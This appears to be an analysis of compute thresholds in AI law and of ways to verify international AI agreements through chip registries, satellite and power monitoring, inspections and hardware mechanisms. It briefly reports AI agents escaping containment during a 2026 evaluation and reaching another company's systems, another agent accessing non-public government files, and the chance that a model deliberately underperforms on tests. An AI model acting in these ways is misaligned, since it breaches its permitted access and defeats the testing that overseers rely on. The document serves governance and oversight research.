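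For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released for anyone to download in July 2024, is about this size. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports a smaller example from the European Commission's guidelines for developers. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which matches the formula.

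Someone who doesn't know a model's size can estimate its training compute from the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculated in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. Training the 400-billion-parameter model would therefore take about 16,000 of these chips twelve weeks, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. A training run of that size leaves traces that an inspector can look for.

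The count can still be ambiguous. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only some of their parameters. If a model has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token, and trains on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the whole model and 4.5 × 10²⁴ for the active part, a twentyfold difference. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, complained that the laws of the time did not specify which figure to use. She preferred to count all the experts, since the model's final performance depends on all of them.

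### The lines in law

OpenAI named no figure, but lawmakers have since chosen several.

| Rule | Line | Status | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP, if the model can also generate language, images or video | In force | Documentation, transparency and a copyright policy |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ FLOP | In force | Notice to the Commission within two weeks, model evaluations, work to reduce serious risks, incident reports and cybersecurity |
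| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 | Reports to the government on training plans, security and test results |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ operations | In force since January 2026 | A public report on each new model and reports of serious incidents. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework |

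A developer of the 400-billion-parameter model would have the full set of European duties but none under SB 53. GPT-4 is a more awkward case for OpenAI, because the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP probably covers it even though OpenAI meant to exempt it. Heim and Koessler listed GPT-4 among the models that outsiders estimated to have crossed that threshold.

These thresholds mostly trigger disclosure and testing. None of the laws in the table requires a developer to get a licence before training, and none lets an outside body decide whether a model can be released. Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, said that New York and Illinois had followed California's approach and that Illinois had added independent checks of key disclosures. The proposed authority's threshold would carry much heavier consequences, including limits on release.

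The European threshold also creates only a presumption of systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge explained in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) that a developer whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP can try to show that the model's capabilities pose no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A similar rule would settle the contradiction in OpenAI's post over a project that uses enormous compute to train a mediocre model. The authority would take charge of the project at first and release the project once tests showed that the model was weak.

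Compute also has a diplomatic advantage because specialists on all sides already use it as a measure, though negotiators would still have to argue about where to set the threshold. Heim and Koessler noted that an early draft of a Chinese AI law listed training compute among the criteria for "critical AI", and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reports that a group of influential scholars in China supports compute thresholds.

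### How a fixed line ages

In 2023, Ho and colleagues cited a tenfold fall every two years in the compute needed for a given level of performance. That is about threefold a year, which is near the low end of the estimates. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a range of threefold to 60-fold a year. The table shows how the compute needed to train a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would fall at three different rates.

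| Yearly improvement | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Time until it costs less than 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 months |

Even at the lowest rate, a threshold set at 10²⁶ to catch a particular dangerous capability would miss it within a year. At the highest rate, the same capability would fall below the EU's 10²³ threshold for ordinary general-purpose models within two years, but that estimate is far from the others and deserves some caution.

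Falling costs make this problem worse. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for a training run of 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million in 2024, excluding staff and earlier experiments. They also cited evidence that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, the same capability costs about $4 million after two years. If they become six times as efficient each year, it costs about $1 million, which a small start-up can raise.

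Leading developers also keep using more compute, so a fixed threshold covers more models over time. As of July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU whose developer had officially reported crossing 10²⁵ FLOP, and a handful of others that had probably crossed it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶. OpenAI had in mind an authority that would monitor a few extraordinary projects, but with either threshold it would soon be monitoring dozens of models, many of them well behind the best.

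A regulator has to lower the threshold to keep catching the same capability, but raise it to keep the workload manageable. Heim and Koessler acknowledged this dilemma and did not claim to have a general solution. They expected regulators to raise the threshold if experience showed that models above it were harmless, or if society learned to cope with a given level of capability.

The EU's experience suggests how slowly such a decision might come. The AI Act obliges the Commission to amend its thresholds when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). In October 2025 the Commission's research centre published a study that recommended regular reviews and a procedure for adjusting the threshold (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*). A review was among the Commission's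 priorities for 2026, according to an internal note (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). In April 2026 Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, even though tens of models were about to cross the threshold (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). In September a survey of compute rules still listed the threshold as 10²⁵ (Ansari, 2026, *Beyond Training*).

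The Commission can change its threshold without reopening the Act. An international authority would need a similar power, because amending a threshold written into a treaty could take years. OpenAI's post does not say who would change the threshold or whether it would be raised or lowered.

### Ways under the line

A developer can also use distillation to get a strong model without a large training run of its own. A large "teacher" model produces examples or answers, and a smaller "student" learns from them. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes a student that comes close to its teacher's ability while staying below 10²⁵ FLOP. The law firm doubted that distillation could be used to escape the EU AI Act, because the Commission can also classify a model by its capabilities. A regime based on compute alone would lack that option. The Act's recitals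 also count the operations used to generate synthetic training data.

Distillation requires a teacher model, and in most cases the teacher's developer will have crossed the threshold. An authority could therefore have some control by setting conditions on who may use the teacher's output. It would have no such control if the teacher's parameters were already public.

The other route is to use the compute when the model runs. A model can write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, or produce many answers and keep the best. OpenAI built its o1 model, released in 2024, around the first method. None of this computation counts as training. Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length and makes repeated attempts. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but he is right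 that none of the regimes he surveyed accounts for this trade-off.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) concludes that extra compute at running time could make the threshold approach unworkable, because someone could use it to raise a model below the threshold to the level of one above it. The paper adds that these gains tend to plateau, so a person who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times more compute might be unable to use most of it. Including running time in the threshold would not be simple either, because the same model would then fall above or below the line depending on what its user was doing.

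*The Closing Window* suggests that if dangerous results take a great deal of computing at run time, they may be feasible only in large data centres. An authority that tracked chips would already be watching those. This would help against someone who has to run a weak model for a very long time, but much less once a model needs only moderate computing to do harm.

### The dispute over compute as a filter

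Specialists disagree about how serious these problems are. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imprecise guide to danger. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to make the model more capable, and greater capability tends to bring more risk, but none of these steps is reliable. They still defend using compute because developers have to plan large training runs in advance and can estimate the compute before starting. Outsiders such as cloud companies can also check the figure without seeing any secret code. A developer that simply cuts its compute to avoid the rules usually ends up with a weaker model, whereas one that wants a low score on a dangerous-capability test can train for it.

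They therefore recommend compute only as a first filter. Regulators would use it to decide which models to look at, and tests of those models would then determine what the developers had to do.

Hooker, a computer scientist who has worked on making models smaller and more efficient, calls the existing thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail. Her evidence is how quickly small models have improved. On a public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 per cent to about 77 per cent in two years. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed the much larger Falcon 180B. She also argues that "scaling laws", the formulas that relate compute to performance, predict how well a model will guess the next word but not which practical abilities will appear, or when. If so, nobody can justify 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ as the point where danger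 begins, and she notes that neither government tried to justify its choice.

The leaderboard evidence is weaker than it looks because parameter count doesn't measure training compute. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion. By the formula above, Llama took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP and Falcon about 3.8 × 10²⁴. Falcon, the weaker model, therefore had 22 times as many parameters but used only about five times as much compute. Both models were also below the EU's threshold, so the comparison shows that compute ranks ordinary models badly, but not that a small training run is likely to produce a model with unprecedented abilities.

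Hooker's point that the figures are arbitrary is harder to answer. Heim and Koessler partly concede it, describing 10²⁶ as a line set above all the models of 2024 because nobody knew what lay beyond it.

Both sides rely on the same estimate, that improvements after the main training run can be equivalent to using 5 to 20 times more training compute. Hooker thinks this makes the threshold meaningless. Heim and Koessler would lower the threshold by a factor of about ten as a safety margin, and they thought in 2024 that later improvements were unlikely to let a model skip several generations. They also advised regulators to count only the compute used in the main run. Neither the EU nor California followed that advice, and the spread of reasoning models has made it look doubtful.

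Much of the remaining disagreement is about what should happen when a model crosses the threshold. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) separates rules about process from rules about substance. If a developer only has to register its model, a badly placed threshold creates a little unnecessary paperwork for some companies. A rule that stops a company from releasing a model needs much more careful justification. OpenAI's proposal would use one threshold to decide both whether the authority examines a project at all and whether it can restrict that project.

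Missing a dangerous model is a more serious mistake. If the model falls below the threshold, the filter does not catch it, and keeping the duties light does not help. This is why Ansari, writing two years after the original exchange, considers training thresholds necessary but not sufficient and wants further controls on how people run models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which calls for a way to pause AI development worldwide, still recommends compute as the main trigger, because no set of tests can cover every danger from an advanced system.

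Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with an annual ranking. Regulators would score models on an index of several measures and examine the top 5 to 10 per cent. This suits a national agency that wants experience with current harms, but it is a poor fit for OpenAI's authority. The top 5 per cent might all be harmless in one year, and in another year models ranked far lower might also be dangerous. A threshold for superintelligence has to depend on what a model can do, regardless of what other models can do.

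### OpenAI's own capability thresholds

OpenAI has used capability thresholds itself since December 2023, when it published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous abilities. The April 2025 version has two levels. A model is "High" if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. In cybersecurity, for example, a Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The framework requires safeguards before OpenAI releases a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one.

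In early August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, it said in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach that level for cybersecurity. Two days later, it began releasing a public version that refuses advanced requests for help with cyberattacks.

This shows why capability is the better basis for deciding what a developer must do. Nobody could have learned from a compute figure for Astra that its hacking ability needed special protection. Astra's capability level also led to a limited release, similar to the "degrees of deployment" that OpenAI had wanted the proposed authority to control. But OpenAI set the threshold, ran the assessment and chose the safeguards itself. For some weeks it had a finished or nearly finished model on its computers without knowing for certain whether the model had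 crossed the threshold.

Heim and Koessler had pointed out two years earlier that testers can show that a model has an ability but can rarely prove that it lacks one. Small changes in the wording of a request can also produce very different results. A developer can choose convenient tests, and a model might deliberately do badly when tested.

Testing can also come too late, or be dangerous in itself. Biometric Update reported in *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* that OpenAI's AI agents escaped containment during an evaluation in July 2026, before any customer could use them, and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An authority that waited for test results before taking charge of the project would have acted too late to prevent the harm.

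The sensible arrangement for an international authority is to use both measures in sequence. A project planning a training run above a certain amount of compute would come under supervision, early enough for the authority to require secure computers and careful testing. The authority would then use the test results to decide whether to keep the restrictions. This is close to what Heim and Koessler recommend and to the structure of the EU AI Act. It is compatible with OpenAI's wording, but it gives up much of the exemption, because some developers would have to undergo tests to prove that they should have been exempt.

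### An open-weight model close behind the frontier

The exemption explicitly covers open-source projects. Most AI models that people call open-source are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in late 2024 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. A year later, it estimated an average lag of about three months.

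Suppose a closed model crosses the authority's capability threshold in January and the authority restricts its release. With open-weight models three to twelve months behind, an open-weight developer will have an equally capable model within a year. If the threshold has stayed fixed, the exemption doesn't cover that model, and the authority must stop the developer from publishing it. If the threshold has risen with the frontier, as Hooker's would, the developer may publish the model freely, and the January restriction will have delayed the release of that capability by no more than a year.

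So only a fixed threshold gives lasting protection, and it eventually brings every sufficiently capable open-weight project under the authority's control. OpenAI's exemption is therefore temporary for any project that keeps improving.

A less obvious problem is that a model that really is below the threshold at release can become more capable afterwards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning, a short further round of training, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute. Other people can also add tools or let the model reason for longer. If such improvements are worth a factor of 5 to 20 in compute, an authority worried about models at 10²⁶ FLOP would have to examine open-weight models from about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The threshold for closed models would be much higher, because their developers can still withdraw or restrict them.

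*The Closing Window* explains why the authority could not correct a mistake later. The parameters of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and no known method can prove that every copy of a model has been deleted. OpenAI's post sets the same threshold for open and closed models. A lower threshold for open-weight models would be easier to justify on safety grounds, but it would most burden the projects that the exemption names.

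### A small model specialised in biology

OpenAI's post named synthetic biology as a comparable danger, so a small model that helps with it is a fair test of the exemption. Heim and Koessler report that specialised biological tools, such as those that predict protein shapes, generally need about a hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models need.

The US executive order of 2023 tried to deal with this, without much success, by setting a separate threshold for biological models at 10²³ operations, a thousandth of its general threshold. Hooker pointed out that xTrimoPGLM, a protein model with 100 billion parameters, exceeded the lower threshold by a factor of six without seeming notably more dangerous than earlier models. About 260 A100 chips running at full speed could train it in twelve weeks, which is within reach of many universities and companies. A developer could also avoid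 the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set. Galactica, a science model from Meta, had some ability with biological sequences but would not have counted as biological.

Heim and Koessler were unsure whether compute thresholds make sense in biology. Researchers have not established how ability grows with compute there, data quality matters more, and a threshold low enough to be useful would cover a very large number of laboratories. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the EU's rules for general-purpose AI do not cover specialised models, even above 10²³ FLOP, if they lack ability across a broad range of tasks.

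A capability threshold could cover a dangerous biological model only if the threshold were specific to biology, because a model that only designs proteins is far from AGI and would fall below a threshold of general ability. OpenAI's post describes a single "significant capability threshold" and proposes an authority for superintelligence, so the most natural reading exempts the biological model. Altman's own example at the Senate hearing, a model that could help create novel biological agents, would cover it.

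The exemption may still be right. A global agency that supervises a few huge AI projects is poorly suited to monitoring thousands of biology laboratories. Governments have more direct tools for that, such as requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. With the exemption, however, the authority would not cover every AI system that might contribute to a catastrophe, and someone else would have to handle the biological risk from smaller models.

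### The comparison with the internet

OpenAI's claim that existing systems carried risks like those of other internet technologies was defensible in May 2023. The known harms of chatbots, such as false information, bias and offensive text, already had counterparts in search engines and social media. Hooker would object that familiar harms can also be serious. She criticised the US threshold because no model then in use met it, so regulators concentrated on imagined future systems while current ones did damage. But her objection is about priorities, and a body limited to existential risk would not have dealt with those harms anyway.

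By 2026 the comparison no longer held for the strongest systems. OpenAI had classed one of its own models as able to open up new ways of causing severe harm, and its agents had reached another company's systems on their own during a test. Biometric Update also reports that in September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal, although a government review found that it had accessed no sensitive personal data. The nearest precedent on the internet is the computer worm, which can also spread further than its author intended but follows instructions written in advance, whereas these agents worked out their own way in.

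OpenAI may still have been right in 2023, since its claim was about "today's systems". But the exemption is weak because it has no expiry date and makes no one responsible for checking whether the comparison still holds. During the voluntary first stage of OpenAI's plan, developers would still make that judgement themselves.

### Does any system of 2026 qualify?

As of October 2026, no publicly known system meets OpenAI's definition of superintelligence. There is no agreement that anyone has built AGI, let alone something dramatically beyond it, and Astra's Critical rating covers only one field.

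The post's other description, "power beyond any technology yet created", is too vague to test, but it is hard to describe a model as more powerful than nuclear weapons when OpenAI can offer it to ordinary subscribers with its most dangerous functions restricted. In August 2026, even *The Closing Window*, which is about how little time governments have left, described catastrophically dangerous models as something companies could soon build.

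OpenAI's ten-year forecast, which runs until 2033, is closer to coming true. Its comparison to the output of a large corporation also raises the question of what to count as one system. A company can run thousands of copies of one model at once, so together they might do the work of a large corporation even if none is superintelligent alone. Hooker made the same complaint about compute thresholds, which apply to single models although much of the danger comes from the larger systems that people build with them.

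On the strict reading, the authority would have nothing to supervise in 2026, and the exemption would cover Astra and everything else on the market. The first system the authority inspected would also be the most dangerous ever built. On the looser reading that Altman's Senate examples suggest, it would probably be at work already. Twenty-two national and European leaders have moved towards the looser reading. Biometric Update reported that in September 2026 they asked UN members to explore an institution that could, among other things, bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

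## Inspection by tracking chips and electricity

OpenAI's hope that an international authority could work rested on tracking compute and energy use. Two months before OpenAI's post, Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a system that would let governments detect forbidden training runs by monitoring chips. Later work suggests that inspectors could find large data centres, but that it would be much harder to learn what the chips inside are doing or to find chips that a government has hidden.

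### Why count chips

Very few companies can make the specialised chips that large training runs need. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that frontier AI chips need. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. With the cooperation of a few governments, an authority could count most new AI chips as they left the factory.

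Electricity, data and algorithms are harder to count than chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that electricity has many other uses, and that data and algorithms take up very little space. Miles Brundage, one of the people OpenAI thanked in its post, co-wrote the paper. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' scientific advisers, also calls computing power one of the most promising places to check what developers do.

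### The size of a training run

The number of chips that a training run needs is:

chips = total operations ÷ (useful operations per chip per second × seconds)

An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format usual for training. If it achieves 40 per cent of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴, one chip would perform 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, five times California's threshold, would need about 160,000 chips to finish in that time.

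Each chip, with its share of the server, draws about 1 kW. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 40 per cent, so a cautious estimate is 1.4 kW per chip and about 225 MW for the whole run. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

The table compares this run and a 10²⁶ FLOP run with SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 site in Memphis. In late 2026, Epoch AI estimated Colossus 2's computing capacity at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, the largest of any known site. One H100-equivalent is the peak performance of one H100 chip.

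| | 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Chips needed for a 90-day run | 32,000 | 160,000 |
| Power, with overheads | 45 MW | 225 MW |
| Share of Colossus 2's computing capacity | 2% | 11% |
| Time if all of Colossus 2 worked on it | 2 days | 10 days |
| Chips needed if the run takes a year | 8,000 | 40,000 |

A training run on 160,000 chips wouldn't fit in an ordinary office building, but the largest data centres have grown so quickly that it would no longer stand out inside one. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record-holder in early 2025 had only 200,000 H100-equivalents. An inspector who finds the Colossus 2 data centre still doesn't know whether it is serving customers, training one very large model or training several smaller ones.

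A developer willing to wait a year can cross 10²⁶ FLOP with about 8,000 chips (the last row of the table). This is a problem for the authority too, because a site with that many chips is close to the smallest that outsiders can reliably find from space.

Baker and colleagues divide the authority's task into four checks: that developers did what they declared, that the declared work follows the rules, that known data centres did no large undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. A cheat will exploit whichever check the authority does worst. The paper describes six largely independent "layers" of verification. Three are technical, using features inside chips, taps on the network between them, or sensors that measure things such as power, and three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence.

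### Chip registries

A registry would record the serial number, owner and location of every AI chip from the factory until its destruction, and inspectors would check random samples. This would show who had enough chips for a large run, but not what they were doing with them.

Researchers have made a rough start on tracking chips using public information. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that much of the rest can be traced, but that about a million chips would still be unaccounted for, six times as many as the larger run in the table needs.

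Chips can also help to verify their own location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a server at a known location sends a signal to a chip, which replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,500 km away. Delaying the reply can make the chip appear farther away than it is, but not closer. According to Scher and Thiergart (2024) in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the weak point is the secret key that proves the chip's identity. Anyone who extracts the key can send the replies from somewhere else.

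The industry has disagreed about whether this is practical. In March 2026 the US Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require a way to locate exported chips, partly because the requirements might be unworkable. But Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could comply, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this.

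At the end of November, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its own location tool, Fleet Intelligence. CBS News reported in *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* that the tool covered more than 100,000 chips. That is roughly half a per cent of Epoch's world total. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which Congress had not yet passed.

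A registry is relatively unintrusive, since it reveals how much computing power a country has and roughly where it is. Baker and colleagues consider this information less sensitive than what the chips compute, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. China may disagree. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that China's cybersecurity regulator had questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give the United States a way into Chinese systems. Nvidia denied that they could.

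### Satellite images and power data

Epoch AI, a small research group with no special legal powers, already monitors many of the world's largest AI sites. It finds them through company announcements, news reports and building permits, then studies satellite images. If it knows which chips a site has, it estimates the site's power by multiplying the number of chips by the power each one needs. Otherwise it bases the estimate on the cooling equipment visible outside. Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) says these estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 per cent of the time.

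The method also works on Chinese sites. In November, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* put Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents. Under the table's assumptions, the site could complete the 10²⁶ run in about five weeks.

Electricity use alone is a poor guide to computing capacity. Before cooling, Horinger draws about 2.1 kW for each H100-equivalent and Colossus 2 draws about 0.85 kW, so an inspector who knew only how much power each site used could misjudge their relative capacity by a factor of two and a half. Power data also cannot distinguish AI training from weather simulation or other heavy scientific computing, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

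Koopmanschap and Barten describe how data centres get harder to detect as they shrink. At 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 10 MW, a data centre needs large cooling towers or chillers that look out of place on such a small building. At 1,000 it can use the kind of rooftop equipment found on hospitals and supermarkets, and at 100 everything fits in a 12-metre container. In a test, an automated image classifier found every known data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it, but the sample was very small. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their 10 MW limit depends on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

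Both runs in the table exceed this limit if they take 90 days at a single site. If the developer spreads the smaller run over a year, its power draw falls to about 8 MW, excluding cooling, which is just below the limit. Better algorithms would also lower the power draw. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a 90-day run that needs 32,000 chips today would need about 3,600 in two years.

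Satellites are the least intrusive method because they need no permission and show only the outside of buildings. Aircraft need access to a country's airspace, and getting detailed electricity records requires help from its power companies.

### On-site inspection

Inspectors could start work immediately if governments let them in. Scher and Thiergart propose that they count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how inspections could work for American export controls. The company submits its records in advance, and inspectors compare the serial numbers on site with those the government holds. They then take photographs stamped with the time and place, and report any discrepancies.

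Inspectors do not need to examine every chip. If 1,000 chips are missing from a declared stock of 100,000, a random check of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. The site's owner must not be able to predict which chips the inspectors will choose, or move chips around ahead of them.

People can also fool inspectors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* mentions a case in which a defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection. It therefore recommends that inspectors check the identity of everyone who claims to represent the company.

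Foreign inspectors who count chips can confirm that the chips are present, but not what they have computed. To count them, the inspectors must enter buildings full of valuable technology. Baker and colleagues suggest that the host's staff accompany them throughout, as in nuclear arms control. This protects a company's trade secrets fairly well as long as the inspectors only read serial numbers. A government would be less willing to accept such visits at a military data centre, where the number of chips might itself be secret.

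### Records of what the chips ran

Shavit proposed three steps for finding out what the chips had been computing. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. The developer would keep enough information about the training run to show how the run produced that snapshot. Supply-chain monitoring would prevent anyone from avoiding the system by collecting untracked chips.

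An inspector could then take two saved versions of the model from different points in training and repeat the training between them with the same data and code. If the result did not roughly match the second saved version, the developer's account would be false. Repeating a few random segments would take far less computing than repeating the whole run. However, a dishonest developer might be able to fake a convincing record, and researchers are still working on tests to catch this.

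The inspector would also need to know that the declared work accounted for all the computing. The approach is similar to the IAEA's accounting for nuclear material:

unexplained chip-hours = available chip-hours − declared chip-hours − idle chip-hours

Small measurement errors matter in a very large data centre. If inspectors at Colossus 2 could account for its computing only to within 11 per cent, somebody could hide the entire 5 × 10²⁶ run in the margin of error. To rule out a 90-day run of 10²⁶, they would need an error below about 2 per cent. Baker and colleagues say that measurements from outside the chips are best suited to cases where significant error bars are acceptable, which is hardly the case at a site this large.

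Network records could reduce the uncertainty. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between an entire cluster of chips and the outside world. This would give inspectors raw evidence, but they would still need to work out whether it matched the developer's declaration. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software can already identify AI training from power use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy, but only where the operator cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator who tries to disguise the work.

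A simpler option is to make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection could carry text to and from users, but not the much larger amount of data that chips must exchange to train one model together. The authority would have to inspect the cables but would not need to see any code.

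Most of this technology is in early trials. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* (2026) says the company is building a pilot system to repeat computations on a rack of Nvidia chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat such tools and publishes the results, including failures. Both companies have an interest in the field's success, but the field needs this kind of testing most.

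Checking these records is more intrusive than the earlier methods because it can involve a company's trained models, data and code. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that a checking method might be acceptable for road-traffic statistics but not for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula. One solution is a secure computer centre where the inspecting side supplies and guards the machines while the developer's side controls everything that leaves the building. The developer's files go in and only a small amount of information comes out, perhaps just "pass" or "fail". Nobody has yet built a centre that the United States and China would both trust. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also considers letting inspectors review training data and new methods, which would expose more of a company's most valuable knowledge.

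### Mechanisms built into the hardware

Chips could keep some of these records themselves. H100s already have counters that track operations and power use, but these are designed for finding faults, and the software that controls the chip can access them. A stronger design would license each chip for a set amount of computing. Once the chip had used that up, it would stop unless it received a new licence. One such design puts up to 10,000 small security circuits on a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100.

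Another approach places a separate "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant case. The processor monitors what enters and leaves the chip and could block work that breaks the rules. Scher and Thiergart thought companies could fit one version to existing chips.

In principle, such features would give the most precise picture of what chips do. But they would have to withstand a government that owns the chips and can take them apart in a laboratory. Security features in ordinary computers have a poor record against much weaker opponents. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student with a laptop who broke a certified Intel security component in 2020. They add that companies usually cannot repair a flaw in the physical design after manufacture. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

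*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that chips need only show evidence of tampering, much as an IAEA seal does, rather than prevent it. This standard is easier to meet, but it relies on inspectors visiting often enough to notice tampering.

The effect on secrecy depends on the design. A counter that reports only a total reveals very little about a model. A licence system is more threatening, because whoever issues the licences can shut down a rival's computers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Infobae reports that the Chip Security Act would not allow remote shutdown, but that Foster intends to propose a stricter law in 2027 requiring advanced chips to have a licence to operate. If the United States alone issued those licences, China would have good reason to avoid American chips.

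### Whistleblowers

A secret training project needs people who can keep quiet. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors listed in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4, 529 in Meta's on Llama 3 and 1,254 in Google DeepMind's on Gemini. These lists probably leave out many of the people who built and maintained the data centres.

Baker and colleagues propose showing employees some of what their employer has declared to the authority, so that they can recognise a lie. Inspectors would meet employees regularly in person, which would make the employees harder to silence, and could offer them anonymity and financial rewards. To protect trade secrets, inspectors would ask only about a narrow, agreed list of subjects.

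A programme like this could begin without new technology, and it could reveal cheating that no instrument would detect, such as a false entry in a chip registry. It would also make the other methods harder to defeat, because anyone who tampered with chips or forged records would need accomplices. But its success is hard to predict. A government can choose a small, loyal group and watch them and their families. AI is also doing more of the work of AI research, so a secret project may need fewer people in future.

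National intelligence agencies can search for violations without a country's consent, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. However, a country accused on the basis of secret intelligence can deny the charge, and other governments may be unable to check it.

Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, recommend combining methods so that each covers the weaknesses of others. Three independent methods that each had a 50 per cent chance of exposing a violation would together have an 87.5 per cent chance. The methods are unlikely to be fully independent, though, since a government that expels inspectors will probably also stop its citizens from talking to them.

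### What could still escape

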